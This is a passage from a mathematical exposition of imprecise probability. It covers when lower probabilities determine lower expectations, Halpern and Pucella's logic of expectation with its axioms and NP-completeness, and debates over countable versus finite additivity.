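The set of three measures from the section on capacities (Example 2.11 in Halpern and Pucella's paper) shows that values on events may not determine the lower expectation. Its measures give the worlds the weights 0, 3/8 and 5/8 in rotation. Adding (5/8, 3/8, 0) as a fourth measure leaves the lower probabilities unchanged but reduces the lower expectation of (1, 2, 3) from 13/8 to 11/8. Halpern and Pucella comment that, given their theorem on belief functions, it should be no surprise that this lower probability is not a belief function. A reader could take this to mean that values on events would determine the lower expectation if the lower probability were a belief function.

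With slightly different numbers, the lower probability is a belief function but the lower expectation differs from expected belief. The measures are (0, 1/3, 2/3), (2/3, 0, 1/3) and (1/3, 2/3, 0). Each single world has lower probability 0 and each pair has lower probability 1/3. The Möbius inverse gives each pair the weight 1/3 and W the weight 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, so this lower probability is a belief function. The expectations of (1, 2, 3) under the three measures are 8/3, 5/3 and 5/3, so the lower expectation is 5/3, whereas expected belief is 1/3 × (1 + 1 + 2) = 4/3.

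The difference arises because the set is too small. Let E be the lower expectation of a set of measures and v its lower probability. The core of v contains the set, so for every gamble X,

E_v(X) ≤ lower expectation of X over the core ≤ E(X).

The first two values are equal for all gambles exactly when v is 2-monotone. The last two are equal for all gambles exactly when the closed convex hull of the set is the whole core, because different closed convex sets have different lower expectations. Halpern and Pucella's theorem holds for the whole core of a belief function but does not extend to smaller sets with the same lower probability.

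In Example 2.11 the core is a hexagon whose corners are the six rearrangements of (5/8, 3/8, 0). The smaller set contains three of these corners and the larger one contains four. Adding the fourth corner corrects the lower expectation of (1, 2, 3), but that of (3, 1, 2) is still 13/8 instead of 11/8. All six corners are needed to get every lower expectation right. For the two linked coins discussed earlier, the first inequality is strict because the lower probability is not 2-monotone, and the second is an equality because the set is the whole core.

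Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, overlook the condition on the core. They state that the Choquet integral of a 2-monotone lower probability equals the lowest expectation over the associated set of measures, which they allow to be any compact set with that lower probability. Example 2.11 is a counterexample, since every finite set is compact and every lower probability on three worlds is 2-monotone. This matters in machine learning, where, as they note, researchers often build such a set from the predictions of several models. *Optimal Transport for ε-Contaminated Credal Sets* (2024) points out that the convex hull of finitely many measures is generally smaller than the core.

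Everyday judgements can also lead to sets that are smaller than the core. In Walley's example, a person judges that a football team is no more likely to win than not, at least as likely to win as to draw, and at least as likely to draw as to lose. The resulting set is a triangle whose corners give a win, a draw and a loss the probabilities (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4). A gamble that pays 1 for a win and −1 for a draw has lower expectation 0 under this set, because a win is at least as likely as a draw. The core of the lower probability also contains the measure (1/3, 1/2, 1/6), which makes a draw more likely than a win and gives the gamble expectation −1/6. If the person learns that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the original set but only 2/5 under the core.

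Observations can cause the same problem in a set that started out as the whole core. Suppose someone learns that at least one of the two linked coins landed heads. Walley calculates that the updated set has two corners, one where both coins certainly landed heads and one where exactly one did, equally likely to be either coin. If the three possible worlds are called "both", "first only" and "second only", the new lower probability is a belief function with mass 1/2 on {both, first only} and 1/2 on {both, second only}. For a gamble that pays 1, 2 and 0 in these worlds, respectively, expected belief gives the value 1/2. But the gamble's expectation is 1 at both corners, so its lower expectation is 1.

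An even weaker test uses only the lower and upper probabilities of single worlds. *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) considers the set of all measures that give each of four worlds a probability between 0.2 and 0.3. A belief function with mass 0.2 on each world and 0.1 on each of {1, 2} and {3, 4} has the same lower and upper probabilities for single worlds. But the lower probability of {1, 2} is 0.5 for the belief function and 0.4 for the set. The set's lower probability is not a belief function, because W, the set of all four worlds, would need mass −0.2.

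### Three functionals on three worlds

Write x, y and z for the payoffs in worlds 1, 2 and 3. The first functional to classify is

5/8 of the lowest payoff + 3/8 of the middle payoff.

The functional is monotone and maps each constant to itself. Single worlds have the value 0 and pairs have the value 3/8, as in Example 2.11. The Choquet integral for these values is the lowest payoff plus 3/8 of the step up to the middle one. This matches the functional's formula, so the functional comes from a capacity. The capacity is 2-monotone because the values of any two distinct pairs add up to 3/4, while those of their union and intersection add up to 1 + 0 = 1. The functional is therefore a lower expectation over the whole hexagon. It is not an expected belief, because the Möbius inverse gives each pair the weight 3/8 and W the negative weight 1 − 9/8 = −1/8.

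Other functionals that weight payoffs by rank follow the same pattern. Let p, q and r be non-negative weights for the lowest, middle and highest payoff, with sum 1. The capacity is r for single worlds and q + r for pairs, so the Möbius weights are r for each world, q − r for each pair and p − 2q + r for W. The functional is a lower expectation if p ≥ q ≥ r, and an expected belief if p + r ≥ 2q as well. The weights (5/8, 3/8, 0) narrowly fail the last condition. The weights (2/3, 1/3, 0), which belong to the core of the belief function in the variant above, meet it with equality. Miranda and colleagues study such functionals as ways of valuing income distributions. In that setting, p > q > r expresses aversion to inequality, since a transfer from a richer person to the next poorer one raises the value if their ranks stay the same.

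The second functional is the example by De Cooman and colleagues from the section on belief functions:

min{y, z, (x + z)/2}.

The functional's values on events form a belief function, but step 3 rules out every capacity as its source, because the functional gives (0, 1, 2) the value 1, while the Choquet integral is 1/2. The functional passes step 4 because it is the minimum of the expectations under (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1/2, 0, 1/2).

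De Cooman and colleagues obtained this functional as the natural extension of a single judgement, that the gamble (0, 1, 2) is worth at least 1. Its expectation is μ(2) + 2μ(3), which is at least 1 exactly when world 3 is at least as probable as world 1. The lower probabilities preserve only one consequence of this judgement, that world 1 has probability at most 1/2. The measure (1/2, 1/2, 0) satisfies this bound but violates the judgement, because its expectation for the gamble is only 1/2.

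The bets (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) also give another way to detect the failure. A coherent lower prevision on all gambles is a Choquet integral if and only if, for any two comonotonic gambles, some measure in M(E) gives both of them their lowest expectation. These two bets are comonotonic, but in this set the first has its lowest expectation only under (1/2, 0, 1/2) and the second only under (0, 1, 0), so the condition fails.

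The third functional is

0.5x + 0.5·max{x, y}.

Worlds 1, 2 and 3 have the values 1, 0.5 and 0, and each larger event has the highest value among its worlds, so the capacity is a possibility measure. The functional is also the Choquet integral for this measure, because both equal x if x ≥ y and 0.5x + 0.5y if y > x, whatever the value of z.

Superadditivity fails, since bets on worlds 1 and 2 are worth 1 and 0.5 separately but only 1 together. The Möbius inverse gives {1, 2} the weight 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, so the capacity is not a belief function. The dual functional, 0.5x + 0.5·min{x, y}, is an expected belief with mass 0.5 on {1} and 0.5 on {1, 2}. The original functional is therefore the upper expectation of a set of probability measures, which a test that stopped at the negative weight would miss.

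## Reasoning from a few stated expectations: a logic and its complexity

The tests in the previous section need a formula for the whole of E, but usually we know only a few of its values, or bounds on them, and want to know what follows. Natural extension can be used to work this out for lower expectations when the premises are prices. Halpern and Pucella developed a logic that also allows premises such as "X is worth more than Y, or a bet on red is worth less than 1/3". It covers probability measures, sets of them, belief functions and possibility measures.

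### The language

The language starts from primitive propositions, such as p and q, each true in some worlds and false in others. "And" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) combine them into formulas. A formula also serves as an indicator function, equal to 1 in worlds where it is true and 0 elsewhere, so formulas can be added. A *propositional gamble* is a sum of formulas with integer coefficients. For example, 2p + 3q pays 2 if only p is true, 3 if only q is true and 5 if both are. An *expectation inequality* compares a weighted sum of expectations with a number, as in e(2p + 3q) − 2e(p) ≥ 1. Statements are built from such inequalities using "and", "or" and "not".

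For the urn, let r mean that the ball is red and b that it is black, so yellow is "neither". The gamble X = (3, 6, 0) becomes 3r + 6b. The statement "red has probability 1/3, and X is worth less than 2" becomes

e(r) = 1/3 ∧ e(−r) = −1/3 ∧ e(¬(r ∧ b)) = 1 ∧ e(3r + 6b) < 2.

The first two parts fix the buying and selling prices of a bet on red, and the third rules out a ball that is both red and black. Multiplying by 3 turns the fractions into integers.

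A *model* consists of a set of worlds, the truth values of the propositions in each world, and a measure of uncertainty. A statement is *satisfiable* if it is true in some model and *valid* if it is true in all of them. A conclusion follows from some premises if no model satisfies the premises together with the negation of the conclusion. What follows depends on how uncertainty is represented. For example, e(b) + e(¬b) = 1 is valid for probability measures, but with the urn's lower expectation the sum is 0 + 1/3.

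Negation matters a great deal here. In *A Probabilistic Logic Based on the Acceptability of Gambles*, Gillett, Scherl and Shafer (2006) study a simpler logic without negation of acceptability. Each sentence is a claim that a gamble is acceptable, meaning that its expectation is at least 0, possibly on some condition. They prove that the same rules are complete for probability measures and for lower previsions, so the same conclusions follow from finitely many premises in both cases. For unconditional gambles, this is because natural extension is the minimum expectation over all measures that fit the premises, so a gamble is acceptable for every lower prevision that fits them exactly when it is acceptable for every such measure.

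Once negation is allowed, a lower expectation can satisfy statements that no single probability measure satisfies. For example, neither X − 3 nor 3 − X is acceptable under the urn's lower expectation, but under any one probability measure, at least one of them is.

### Four axiom systems

All four systems include ordinary propositional reasoning, all valid facts about linear inequalities between numbers, and monotonicity: e(γ₁) ≤ e(γ₂) whenever γ₁ never pays more than γ₂, whatever the truth values of the propositions. The other axioms come from the characterisation theorems:

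| Representation | Further axioms |
|---|---|
| Probability measures | e(γ₁ + γ₂) = e(γ₁) + e(γ₂); e(aφ) = a·e(φ); e(true) = 1; e(false) = 0 |
| Sets of measures (lower expectation) | e(γ₁ + γ₂) ≥ e(γ₁) + e(γ₂); e(aγ + b·true) = a·e(γ) + b for a ≥ 0 |
| Belief functions | the same scaling axiom; inclusion-exclusion for gambles; additivity for comonotonic gambles |
| Possibility measures | the same scaling axiom; additivity for comonotonic gambles; if e(φ₁) ≥ e(φ₂), then e(φ₁ ∨ φ₂) = e(φ₁) |

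For instance, the axioms for sets prove that X is worth at least 1 if a bet on red is worth 1/3:

1. The gamble 3r never pays more than 3r + 6b, so e(3r) ≤ e(3r + 6b) by monotonicity.
2. The scaling axiom gives e(3r) = 3e(r).
3. Since e(r) = 1/3, it follows that e(3r + 6b) ≥ 1.

Step 1 compares gambles, which obey different laws from numbers. Any number is at least 0 or at most 0, but the gamble r − b is neither, because it pays 1 on red and −1 on black. Halpern and Pucella report that their conference paper mistakenly used the laws for numbers here. The journal version gives a separate complete axiom system for inequalities between gambles.

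The inclusion-exclusion axiom needs the maximum and minimum of gambles, which the language can express by splitting into cases. For example, the maximum of 2p and 3q is 3q + 2(p ∧ ¬q).

The comonotonic axiom needs a correction. Halpern and Pucella state it for gambles c₁φ₁ + … + cₘφₘ and d₁φ₁ + … + dₘφₘ, where the formulas are mutually exclusive and neither list of coefficients ever decreases, but they do not require the formulas to cover every case. For the single formula b with coefficients −1 and 1, their axiom gives e(−b) + e(b) = 0, but in the urn e(−b) = −2/3 and e(b) = 0. The two gambles are not comonotonic, because both pay 0 when the ball is not black, while −b pays −1 and b pays 1 when it is. The axiom is sound if the formulas must cover every case, and the completeness proof needs it only in that form.

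An earlier section showed that comonotonic additivity is redundant for expected belief when the expectation function is defined on all gambles. The axiom may still be needed in the logic, where a proof can use only finitely many instances of the other axioms.

### Why completeness is harder for sets

An axiom system is *complete* if it proves every valid statement, or equivalently, if every statement that it cannot refute has a model. The usual proof in modal logic extends such a statement to a maximal consistent list of statements and constructs a model from the list. This fails here because the list might contain

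e(p) > 0, e(p) ≤ 1, e(p) ≤ 1/2, e(p) ≤ 1/3, …

A proof uses only finitely many premises, and any finite part of this list has a model in which e(p) is small enough. So no proof from the axioms can refute the list, even though no real value of e(p) satisfies all of it.

Halpern and Pucella instead turn one statement at a time into a finite system of linear inequalities, with a variable for each expectation. If the system has no solution, the axiom about linear inequalities refutes the statement. The hard part is including enough instances of the other axioms in the system to ensure that every solution comes from a model.

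N propositions have 2^N possible combinations of truth values. For a probability measure, additivity reduces every expectation to the probabilities of these combinations, so it is enough to require that these probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1. For belief functions and possibility measures, the layer formula reduces every expectation to the values of events, of which there are finitely many, 2^(2^N).

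Neither reduction works for sets of measures, because a lower expectation's values on events do not determine its other values. Superadditivity and scaling then apply to infinitely many combinations of gambles. Natural extension solves this problem. The values assigned to the gambles in the statement extend to a lower expectation exactly when they are coherent, meaning that no package of cash and non-negative amounts of the other gambles justifies a higher value for any of them. There are infinitely many packages, but finitely many linear inequalities describe them, so they form a region with finitely many corners and finitely many unbounded edges. The value of a package is linear, so it is highest at a corner unless it grows without limit along an unbounded edge, and it is enough to check the corners and these edges. Each check is one inequality, which the axioms for sets of measures can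 prove.

For example, the incoherent prices from the section on lower previsions become the statement

e(p) = 0.3 ∧ e(q ∧ ¬p) = 0.3 ∧ e(p ∨ q) = 0.5.

Since p ∨ q is the sum of the other two gambles, the system contains the inequality e(p) + e(q ∧ ¬p) ≤ e(p ∨ q), which would require 0.6 ≤ 0.5.

The printed proof uses only the corners and assumes that a highest value always exists, which is not quite right. If a proposed solution gave a one-unit bet the value 5, then t bets minus t in cash would never pay more than 0, but their value would be 4t, which grows without limit as t increases. Adding the inequalities for the edges excludes such solutions, so the theorem still holds.

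Another approach allows rules with infinitely many premises. One such rule could infer e(p) ≤ 0 from all the bounds 1/n, which would make the list above inconsistent. Savić, Doder and Ognjanović use infinitary axiom systems to prove *strong* completeness, meaning that every consistent list, even an infinite one, has a model. Their logics cover upper and lower probabilities of events, not expectations of gambles.

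### Comparison with a logic of events

The expectation logic extends one that Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo presented in *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*. Statements in the earlier logic compare the likelihoods of events, as in "A is at least twice as probable as B". The likelihood ℓ(φ) of an event equals the expectation of its indicator, so every statement about likelihoods is also a statement about expectations.

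For probability measures, additivity translates in the other direction too: e(2p + 3q) becomes 2ℓ(p) + 3ℓ(q). The translation is at most a constant factor longer than the original. For belief functions and possibility measures, we can use the layers of the gamble:

e(2p + 3q) = 2ℓ(p ∨ q) + ℓ(q) + 2ℓ(p ∧ q).

The first layer covers the worlds where the gamble pays at least 2, the second covers those where it pays at least 3, and the third covers those where it pays 5. The two logics are therefore equally expressive in these three cases.

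Halpern and Pucella use an example with three worlds to prove that no translation exists for sets of measures. Proposition p is true in worlds 1 and 2, and q only in world 2, so p + q has the values (1, 2, 0). The first set consists of the measures (1/3, 2/3, 0), (0, 1/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 0, 1/3) from the previous section. The second set adds (1/3, 0, 2/3). Both sets give every event the same lower probability, so they satisfy the same statements about likelihoods. But the lower expectation of p + q is 2/3 for the first set and 1/3 for the second, so e(p + q) > 1/2 is true only for the first.

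The reason is that a sum depends on how p and q behave under the same measure:

| Measure | Probability of p | Probability of q | Expectation of p + q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 2/3, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
| (0, 1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (2/3, 0, 1/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (1/3, 0, 2/3), second set only | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |

Only the fourth measure gives both p and q their lowest probabilities. A logic of events can express only the two separate minima, 1/3 and 0, which are the same for both sets. For the same reason, as Halpern and Pucella's earlier *A logic for reasoning about upper probabilities* notes, a logic of upper probabilities cannot express that a person accepts a gamble.

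### The length of the translation

The layer formula has one term for each payoff above the lowest, so it can be very long. Let

γ = p₁ + 2p₂ + 4p₃ + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹pₙ.

Each combination of truth values gives a different payoff, from 0 to K = 2ⁿ − 1. The gamble has n terms, but its translation has K terms, which is more than a million when n = 20. Halpern and Pucella did not know whether a shorter translation exists.

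In general it does not. Suppose there is one world for each combination of truth values, and consider possibility measures under which a world is less possible the more γ pays there. Let πₖ be the possibility of the world where γ pays k. The possibility of a non-empty event is then πₖ, where k is the lowest amount γ pays in that event, and e(γ) = π₁ + … + π_K.

Suppose that some combination of likelihood inequalities is equivalent to e(γ) ≥ 1. The truth value of e(γ) ≥ 1 changes wherever we cross the surface π₁ + … + π_K = 1, but the combination can change truth value only where one of its inequalities becomes an equation. Finitely many other equations cannot cover the whole surface, so one of the inequalities must have exactly this surface as its boundary. That inequality must contain all K numbers π₁, …, π_K, and each likelihood term gives only one of them, so it has at least K terms.

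The same argument works for belief functions whose masses lie on the nested events "γ pays at least k". The beliefs in these events replace the πₖ.

### Small models and NP-completeness

We can search for a model directly, so a long translation does not make the logic hard to decide. The systems of inequalities from the completeness proofs are far too large to use in this search, since ten propositions give 1,024 combinations of truth values and 2¹⁰²⁴ events. But most of the variables can be 0, because if a system of r linear equations and inequalities has a non-negative solution, it has one with at most r positive entries, however many variables there are.

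Halpern and Pucella use this fact to prove that every satisfiable statement has a small model. Let L be the length of the statement, counting each coefficient as one symbol. If the statement contains "or", satisfying one alternative is enough.

For sets of measures, each of the k gambles in the statement gets its own measure, the one that is least favourable to it. The variables are the weights that these measures give to the combinations of truth values. There are three kinds of condition:

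- The weights of each measure sum to 1, which takes k equations.
- No gamble has a lower expectation under another gamble's measure than under its own, which takes k² − k inequalities.
- The inequalities in the statement hold.

This makes fewer than L² conditions in total, so some solution has at most L² positive weights. The resulting model has at most L² worlds and L measures.

For belief functions, the variables are the masses of events. Expected belief is linear in the masses, so at most L of them need to be positive. An event with positive mass may contain many worlds, but we need to keep only one worst world for each gamble, so L² worlds are again enough. For possibility measures, the proof keeps the nested events of the original model and changes only their masses.

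A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. The small model serves as the certificate here, since its weights are fractions of moderate length. To check it for a set of measures, we calculate each gamble's expectation under every measure in the model, take the lowest, and test the inequalities. The problem is also at least as hard as deciding propositional satisfiability, because we can replace each proposition p in a formula with the statement e(p) = 1. Satisfiability is therefore NP-complete for all four representations, as it is for the corresponding logics of probability, upper probability and belief, even though the expectation logic for sets of measures is more expressive than the logic of upper probability.

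A small model in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false certifies that the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

### Nested statements and degrees of truth

This logic applies e only to gambles on ordinary propositions, so it cannot express the lower probability that another lower probability exceeds 1/2. Doder, Savić and Ognjanović prove that a logic with such nested statements about upper and lower probabilities is decidable.

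Other logics replace true and false with degrees of truth. *A logical characterization of coherence for imprecise probabilities* (2016) uses such a logic to characterise coherence for upper and lower previsions. *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) changes the underlying propositional logic to allow incomplete or contradictory evidence. It proves completeness for belief functions in this setting, both for many-valued statements and for inequalities like those of Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo. It also translates between the two, but leaves the complexity of the many-valued version open.

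Kozhemiachenko and Sedlár (2025), in *Complexity of Łukasiewicz Modal Probabilistic Logics*, treat "p is probable" as a statement whose degree of truth is the probability of p. Their operator □ gives a statement's lowest degree of truth across the situations an agent considers possible. In their example, a robot fetches the correct item from a warehouse with probability 0.8 if the light is on and 0.2 if it is off. For an agent who does not know whether the light is on, □ gives 0.2. Deciding what follows is PSPACE-complete if each situation has finitely many alternatives. PSPACE contains NP and may be larger, but this language also allows nested operators and products of probabilities.

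This language can also express lower expectations, since □ can apply to a sum. If the alternatives carry the measures from the example with p + q, applying □ to half the probability of p plus half the probability of q gives 1/3 for the first set and 1/6 for the second. Applying □ to each probability before adding gives 1/6 for both sets.

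## What changes with infinitely many worlds

Every satisfiable statement in the expectation logic has a model with finitely many worlds, but many questions have infinitely many possible answers, such as how many tosses it takes for a coin to land heads. With infinitely many worlds, a gamble can have infinitely many payoffs. We assume for now that every gamble is bounded, meaning its payoffs lie between two fixed numbers.

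### Linearity gives only finite additivity

Let E be linear and monotone with E(1) = 1 on all bounded gambles over an infinite set W, and set μ(A) = E(1_A) as in the finite proof. The fourth step of that proof, which expresses a gamble as a sum over its payoffs, no longer works if the gamble has infinitely many payoffs. For such a gamble X, let Xₙ be X with each payoff rounded down to a multiple of 1/n. Since Xₙ has finitely many payoffs, μ determines E(Xₙ). Since Xₙ ≤ X ≤ Xₙ + 1/n, E(X) is within 1/n of E(Xₙ) by monotonicity. E(X) is therefore the limit of E(Xₙ) as n grows, so μ still determines E.

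The third step shows that μ(A ∪ B) = μ(A) + μ(B) for disjoint events, and repeating it covers any finite number of them. This property is *finite additivity*. Standard probability theory also requires *countable additivity*:

μ(A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ …) = μ(A₁) + μ(A₂) + …

for every infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events. No finite number of repetitions reaches an infinite union, and the equation can in fact fail.

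*The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (Regazzini, 2012) gives a construction on the positive integers. The probability of a set is the limit, as n grows, of its share of the first n numbers. The set of even numbers gets 1/2 and every finite set gets 0. Some sets have no such limit. For instance, the share of numbers whose first digit is 1 keeps oscillating between about 1/9 and 5/9. But a theorem of de Finetti guarantees that the assignment extends coherently to all sets, in many different ways.

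Under any of these extensions, each number has probability 0 and the set of all numbers has probability 1. The indicator of "at least n" decreases pointwise to 0 as n grows, because n eventually exceeds any given number, but its expectation is 1 for every n.

Coherent prices can also allow a loss in every world. For example, a gamble might pay 1/k if the number is k. It pays at most 1 on the numbers below n, which have probability 0, and at most 1/n on the rest. Its expectation is therefore at most 1/n for every n, so it is 0. Someone who sells the gamble at that price loses money in every world. Coherence allows this because, with infinitely many worlds, it only forbids losses that exceed some fixed positive amount in every world, and the loss here approaches 0 as k grows. *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions* shows that coherent prices which allow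 a loss in every world cannot come from a countably additive measure.

### Daniell's condition and the Riesz theorem

P. J. Daniell found the condition that excludes such examples. It requires E(Xₙ) to tend to 0 whenever gambles X₁ ≥ X₂ ≥ … fall to 0 in every world.

This supplies what the third step lacks. Let A be the union of disjoint events A₁, A₂, …, and let Rₙ be the part of A outside the first n of them. Finite additivity gives

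μ(A) = μ(A₁) + … + μ(Aₙ) + μ(Rₙ).

The indicators of the events Rₙ fall to 0 in every world, so μ(Rₙ) tends to 0 and countable additivity follows.

Conversely, suppose μ is countably additive and c is an upper bound for X₁. For any ε > 0, Xₙ is at most ε + c·1_{Xₙ > ε}, and the events Xₙ > ε shrink to the empty event. Their probabilities therefore tend to 0 (*Subjective inference* (2025) uses this form of the condition for events), and hence so does E(Xₙ).

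Daniell's theorem also covers functions E whose domain contains no indicators, provided the domain contains the constants and is closed under addition, scaling, maxima and minima. The finite proof starts by setting μ(A) = E(1_A), which is then impossible. But the indicator of "X > c" is the limit of the increasing sequence of gambles min(1, n·max(X − c, 0)), and Daniell's condition ensures that the limit of their expectations depends only on the event.

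The Riesz representation theorem needs no extra condition on E, because it restricts the gambles. If W is a compact metric space, such as the interval from 0 to 1, then every linear, monotone E on the continuous gambles with E(1) = 1 is the expectation of exactly one countably additive probability measure. This is because Daniell's condition holds automatically. Let continuous gambles Xₙ fall to 0 in every world. For any ε > 0, the worlds where Xₙ < ε form an open set that grows with n, and these sets together cover W. Since W is compact, finitely many of them cover it, so the largest of those is all of W. From that n on, Xₙ is below ε in every world, so its expectation is below ε too. *Riesz integral representation theory* (2007), which treats much more general integrals, also gets countable additivity from compact sets.

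The theorem does not cover discontinuous gambles. Regazzini retells an example from de Finetti's first paper on the subject, in which the probability is spread over a sequence that decreases to 0, such as 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, with each point having probability 0. The expectation of a continuous gamble is then its payoff at 0, so the Riesz measure puts all its weight on 0. The indicator of the point 0 therefore has expectation 1 under the Riesz measure but 0 under the original E, although the two agree on every continuous gamble.

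### Is countable additivity a requirement of rationality?

De Finetti objected to requiring countable additivity. Consider a lottery with one ticket for each natural number. Countable additivity rules out treating all tickets as equally likely, because their probabilities would sum to infinity if each were positive and to 0 if each were 0. A person must instead give nearly all the probability to some finite set of tickets, whatever they think about the lottery. De Finetti thought it strange that a formal axiom should dictate this.

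In an exchange of open letters with de Finetti in 1930, Maurice Fréchet agreed that countable additivity does not follow from finite additivity. He proposed to adopt it by definition, as measure theory does, and to leave the probabilities of problematic events undetermined. De Finetti answered that probability already has a meaning, so a convention cannot settle whether a union of countably many events of probability 0 also has probability 0. His coherence principle did not require that it does. Savage took the same view, and *On rereading Savage* (2021) adds that Kolmogorov, whose axioms made countable additivity standard, thought its empirical meaning almost impossible to explain.

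The main reply is a betting argument with infinitely many bets. Someone who gives every ticket probability 0 will sell a one-unit bet on each ticket for nothing, and will then pay out 1 whichever ticket wins. De Finetti knew this and limited coherence to finite combinations of bets. He argued that the reply is circular, because only someone who already accepts countable additivity has reason to think that infinitely many fair bets add up to a fair one.

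Vann McGee raised a different difficulty, which Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, tries to answer. McGee described a series of bets on a fair coin:

- The first loses 1 on heads and wins 3 on tails.
- The second loses 4 if the first toss is tails, and wins 12 if the first tails comes on the second toss.
- The third loses 12 if the first tails comes on the second toss, and wins 32 if it comes on the third.

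The series continues in this way, and each bet has an expected gain of 1. But the next bet's loss cancels each win, so someone who takes all the bets is certain to lose 1, even if their probabilities are countably additive. Such losses are not a sign of irrationality if nobody can avoid them.

Lopez-Wild points out that McGee's stakes grow without limit, and relies on a theorem by the statistician David Freedman. If the running total of the bets must stay within a fixed bound, countably additive probabilities avoid a sure loss, because the expected total is the limit of the expected running totals, which are all 0 for fair bets. Probabilities that aren't countably additive still lead to a sure loss. In the lottery, for example, the loss is certain even though the running loss never exceeds 1.

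This answers McGee's objection but not de Finetti's, and it raises the question of why only countably many bets should be allowed. *Finite Additivity, Complete Additivity, and the Comparative Principle* (Seidenfeld, Kadane and colleagues, 2023) applies the same reasoning to a number drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. Each point has probability 0, so a person who gives away a bet on every point is also certain to lose 1. If any infinite package of fair bets is allowed, the argument rules out every continuous distribution, which hardly any defender of countable additivity wants.

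Kenny Easwaran avoids this problem by requiring only bets that the person strictly prefers to take. A seller could ask 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … for the lottery tickets, collect 1/2 and still lose 1/2 for certain. But uncountably many positive prices always add up to infinity, so the argument seems to require countable additivity and nothing stronger, as its defenders want. Seidenfeld and his co-authors reply that the problem returns with conditional bets. For a countably additive probability under which some uncountable union of null events has positive probability, there are infinite packages of strictly favourable bets, some of them conditional, that lose for certain. In each world all but two of these bets lapse, so no infinite sum of payments arises. The betting argument therefore persuades only someone who accepts infinite packages and has a separate reason to exclude these.

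*Beyond finite additivity* (Howson 2024) discusses another argument, which concerns learning and uses an example by the mathematician Lester Dubins. A number comes either from de Finetti's lottery or from a source that produces n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and a person gives each hypothesis probability 1/2. Whatever number appears, it had probability 0 under the lottery and a positive probability under the other source, so Bayes's theorem reduces the probability of the lottery to 0. The person knows this before seeing the number but still gives the lottery probability 1/2.

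The example violates *conglomerability*, the requirement that the probability of an event lie between its lowest and highest conditional probabilities given the cells of a partition. *Williams Coherence and Beyond* explains that Walley requires conglomerability for conditional previsions, while Williams and de Finetti do not. De Finetti said that such surprises seem paradoxical only until we get used to them. Howson finds that evasive and proposes that if each of countably many propositions has probability 1, so does their conjunction. This rule excludes both the lottery and Dubins's example, but it is weaker than countable additivity. An equal mixture of the lottery and the measure 1/2ⁿ on the natural numbers satisfies the rule, since only the empty event has probability 0, but the probabilities of the single numbers add up to only 1/2.

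Data cannot settle whether probabilities must be countably additive. Regazzini describes a finitely additive probability for an endless series of coin tosses. Any finite run of results has its usual probability, yet the proportion of heads tends to 0 with probability 1, because the coin lands tails forever from some toss onward. De Finetti's lottery selects that toss, so it almost certainly lies beyond any given point. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) constructs another case that no finite amount of information can distinguish from a countably additive one. Mathematicians use countable additivity to prove theorems about limits, such as the strong law of large numbers, but that is a reason of convenience, which is not the kind de Finetti had asked for.

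### Coherent lower previsions

Walley's axioms apply unchanged to bounded gambles on an infinite W. As in the finite case, they imply uniform continuity:

|E(X) − E(Y)| ≤ sup |X − Y|.

Daniell's condition asks for more, because gambles can fall to 0 in every world without ever being uniformly small.

De Cooman and colleagues use length on the real line to show what happens without uniform continuity. They consider the gambles that have finitely many steps and are 0 outside a bounded interval, and define Γ as the signed area under the graph. Γ is linear and monotone. But the gamble that pays 1/n on the interval from 0 to n and 0 elsewhere has area 1 for every n, although it shrinks uniformly to 0 as n grows. So no multiple of a coherent lower prevision on all bounded gambles can agree with Γ. The constant gamble 1 is at least the indicator of every interval from 0 to n, so a monotone extension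 of Γ would have to give it a value of at least n for every n. No real number is that large, so we can't divide by the value of 1 as we do in the finite case.

The correspondence with sets of measures still holds if the measures need only be finitely additive. The Hahn–Banach theorem provides the separation, replacing the nearest-point construction, which no longer works. Coherent lower previsions then correspond to the non-empty, compact, convex sets of finitely additive probabilities, where measures converge if their expectations of each bounded gamble converge. Because these sets are compact, for each bounded gamble some measure in the set attains the lower expectation.

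Countably additive measures alone may not attain a lower expectation. On the natural numbers, the infimum of the payoffs is a coherent lower prevision, and it is the lower expectation over all countably additive measures. The gamble that pays 1/k on the number k has lower expectation 0, but every countably additive measure gives it a positive expectation. De Finetti's lottery, which is only finitely additive, gives it 0. All measures in M(E) are countably additive exactly when the *upper* expectation satisfies Daniell's condition. If the upper expectation satisfies it, so does the expectation under each measure in M(E), because it is no larger. The converse follows from the compactness argument used for the Riesz theorem, applied to the measures in M(E) instead of the worlds.

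Caprio and colleagues avoid finitely additive measures by assuming a compact metric space and judging convergence only by continuous gambles. Closed convex sets of countably additive measures are then compact, though Caprio and colleagues note that this setting is narrower than Walley's.

### Capacities, belief functions and possibility measures

Schmeidler's theorem also carries over to bounded gambles. Its conditions imply the same uniform continuity, so rounding the payoffs reduces the general case to finitely many layers. Further continuity conditions concern limits. The Choquet integral respects limits of increasing gambles exactly when v(Aₙ) tends to v(A) for every sequence of events that grows to A, and it respects limits of decreasing gambles exactly when the same holds for shrinking events. For a finitely additive probability the two conditions are equivalent. For capacities they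 are independent, as four examples on the natural numbers show. Each gives the listed events the value 1 and all others 0:

| Events with value 1 | Choquet integral of X | Continuous for growing events | Continuous for shrinking events |
|---|---|---|---|
| only W | infimum of X | no | yes |
| all non-empty events | supremum of X | yes | no |
| events that omit only finitely many numbers | lower limit of X | no | no |
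| infinite events | upper limit of X | no | no |

If v(Aₙ) tends to 1 whenever the events Aₙ grow to W, then every measure in the core is countably additive, since it gives each Aₙ at least v(Aₙ).

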